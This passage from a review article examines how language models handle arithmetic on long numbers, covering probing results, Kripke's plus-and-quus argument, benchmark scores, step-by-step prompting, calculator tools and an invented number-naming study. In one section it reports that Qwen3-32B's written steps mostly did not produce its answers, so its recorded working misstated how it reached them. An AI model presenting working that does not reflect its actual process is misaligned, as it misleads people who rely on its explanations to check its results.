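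That conclusion is sound, but the probe provides little evidence about why the long sums fail. All of its numbers had at most three digits, far inside the training range, so the last digit of a 17-digit sum may not be readable at all. Even for short numbers, the last two digits together were mostly unreadable. Despite its low probe score, the plain model must have calculated the last digit somewhere, because it got 94.44% of sums in the training range right. But the digit wasn't in a form that a linear probe could read at that point.

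### The plus and quus argument

Barman and colleagues use these results to support Kripke's argument about "quus", the operation that matches addition only for numbers below 57. Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. The doubt is about what makes "plus" mean addition and not quus for someone who has never added larger numbers. Barman and colleagues consider several replies, for people and for language models:

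- A trained model has a disposition to answer new problems in a certain way. But the sceptic can ask what shows that this is a disposition to add and not to "quadd".
- Designers can build in a bias towards the right rule. Transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure if someone sets their weights. According to the paper, that doesn't show that they can learn new rules from examples.
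- A learner can settle on the right rule as the evidence grows. To judge "all numbers in this sequence are positive", for instance, it can assume the claim is true and change its mind once if a counterexample turns up. This assumes that the words keep the same meaning as the sequence gets longer, which is exactly what the sceptic doubts.
- Kripke's own answer is that a community keeps correcting its members. A model at test time has no such community, only a benchmark with a fixed set of answers.

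Barman and colleagues conclude from this that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use. A model that had learned the rule should get gradually worse as numbers get longer, because of limits such as memory, while one that had learned only local patterns should fail abruptly.

The logical point is right, but the addition experiments don't test it. It also applies to a model that adds 200-digit numbers perfectly, because that model could still fail at 201 digits. The point doesn't predict where a network will fail, or that it will fail within any testable range. Barman and colleagues also write that stronger position signals or tools might extend the range, and that this would be consistent with their argument because such methods add structure beyond the examples. But if both success and failure are consistent with the argument, neither is evidence for it.

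The experiments do measure how much a particular bias helps. Abacus-style column IDs contain no rule for carrying, yet they changed how the network generalized from the same kind of examples. The decline from 91.80% to 72.85% and 34.20% looks less abrupt than the plain version's fall to zero. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both representing the numbers and applying the rule, and that their probes don't fully separate these abilities. The high columns may have had gaps in their training, which makes difficulty representing the numbers a serious possible explanation for the decline.

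### Large models on long numbers

Most large models have no special number encoding, so their results show what scale and ordinary training can do without one. Yang and colleagues based their benchmark on school curricula. It pairs 17 tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, which gives 41 meaningful combinations. Each combination has 1,000 questions per number length, with up to 20 digits in the harder tasks and up to 100 in the easier ones.

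In 2024, when GPT-4o had to answer without tools or written steps, its accuracy on whole-number addition was almost 100% for one to four digits, about 80% for five to eight, 40% for nine to fourteen and 15% for fifteen to twenty. It also had trouble finding a particular digit in a number with 61 to 100 digits. It was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models Yang and colleagues tested were better at comparing numbers of equal length that began with the same digits than numbers of different lengths, although most people would find the second task easier. Numbers of equal length are already aligned, so this suggests that the models made poor use of length.

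Ni ran the benchmark on newer models and grouped the questions by length, inside or outside a reference range. The table gives accuracy in percent. Digit match is available only for the first two models.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, inside | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| Exact match, outside | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
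| Digit match, inside | 89.5 | 88.2 | – | – |
| Digit match, outside | 65.2 | 62.0 | – | – |

These ranges are the benchmark's, not those of the models' training data, and Ni doesn't state how many digits they cover. The companies may have trained their models on longer numbers than any in the test. The drop outside the range shows that longer numbers were harder, but neither it nor Gemini 3's 85.0% measures extrapolation as defined here. The review also warrants some caution as a source, because it attributes the benchmark to the wrong authors and one of its references still includes a note to check the details before submission.

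Good scores on this benchmark don't guarantee that a model uses numbers well in context. GPT-5.4 had the lowest exact-match scores in the table but solved 96.8% of the problems in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with varied numbers. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved 26.4%.

Models can also fail on long numbers even when they find the right formula. Barman and colleagues took 214 school word problems and asked models for a general formula, such as (a − b − c)d for the income from eggs left after breakfast and baking. The models then applied their formula to a similar problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, found the correct formula for 191 problems. It then got 181 answers right with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy across all 214 problems fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, even though it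 still found more than 85% of the formulas. Many of these problems involve multiplication, which is harder than addition at any length.

### Written steps

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model work on a few digits at a time and use its own text as memory. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a short program line by line, recording the value of each variable as it changed. Its accuracy was 0.67 on remainders with six-digit numbers, compared with 0.08 for the version fine-tuned to answer directly. Its accuracy on multiplying fractions with three-digit parts was 0.88, compared with 0.20.

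The steps took about 17 times as long as a direct answer. Within Yang and colleagues' limit of 2,000 tokens, the method could add numbers of up to 20 digits and multiply numbers of up to 12, but find remainders only for numbers of up to six. That limit now looks low, since Gemini 3 on its high setting used an average of 6,084 tokens for reasoning alone.

Giving a model the rule in its prompt is less reliable. Barman and colleagues gave several models a procedure for column addition and asked them to record every step. At each step, the model had to remove the last digit of both numbers, add the two digits and the carry, and put the new digit in front of the answer so far. With this procedure, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35 digits, where it still did better than with direct answers (26%) or ordinary step-by-step work (14%). For most of the other models, the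 procedure lowered accuracy at nearly every length.

Qwen3-32B mostly did not get its answers from the steps it wrote. It removed the digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same value. The digit it added to the answer was right in only 14.2% of steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 as the new digit at every step and its steps gave 100000, but it then answered 96460, which is correct. Of its 594 correct sums, only 28 matched the result of its recorded steps.

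These tests had the reasoning mode switched off, so they are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length. In Ni's results for Gemini 3, the high reasoning setting raised accuracy outside the reference range from 63.4% to 85.0%. The gain was about three times as large for arithmetic and work with individual digits as for tasks such as comparing numbers or converting their format. At that setting, accuracy on the longer numbers outside the range was almost the same as inside it.

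This took 6,247 tokens per question instead of 293, about 21 times as many. Accuracy inside the range also fell, from 92.5% to 86.4%. Ni attributes the drop to "overthinking" but doesn't analyse the errors. The model probably wrote out some of its working in the minimal setting, where its visible output averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 in the high setting. The minimal setting may therefore not have tested direct answers alone.

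A special encoding would mainly save these models computation. A model that could add two 30-digit numbers correctly in one pass wouldn't need thousands of tokens to do it. This would matter most in tasks with many small calculations, such as checking a financial report.

### Tools

For calculations that have to be right, Ni recommends that the model write a short program for a computer to run. Ordinary software can add whole numbers of any practical length exactly, so the model no longer has to align digits or carry. The model still has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers into the program correctly. Yang and colleagues excluded tools from their tests because calling one for every number slows a model down, and because they think a general model should be able to do basic arithmetic by itself.

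A model with a built-in calculator doesn't need a separate program. *IGC* is one example, and OccamLLM (2024) is another. Dutulescu and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe OccamLLM as connecting the language model's internal vectors to a component that calculates exactly in a single step, without fine-tuning the model.

Tools don't help a model that has misunderstood the rule. Li and Sproat (2026) found this with number names in *Boring Problems Revisited*. They invented six languages with different ways of naming numbers. In the simplest, 2022 is "kei kero kei fotik sei", meaning "two thousand two ten two". The models received a few dozen examples and had to name 500 other numbers between 1 and 999,999, either by reasoning or by writing and running a program.

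Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on three of the six languages when it reasoned, and got almost no names completely right when it wrote programs. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages. In the other two, its answers differed from the answer key because the key had a bug.

In the four languages without the bug, the largest example was 200,000. About four fifths of the numbers up to 999,999 are larger than that, so Opus 4.8 was extrapolating in most cases, although the examples already included six-digit numbers. In the other two languages, Li and Sproat had accidentally left out the examples from 100,000 upwards, so the model had to extend the system from five digits to six. The model had surely read about many real number systems in training, so this test differs from learning addition from sums alone.

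The bug is a small real case of plus and quus. In these two languages, "one" comes before the word for thousand, while other multipliers come after it. But the answer key also put every multiplier that begins with the digit 1, such as 163, before the word for thousand. The examples that might have revealed this rule were missing, so Opus 4.8 applied the exception only to "one", which Li and Sproat consider the more natural rule for a human language.
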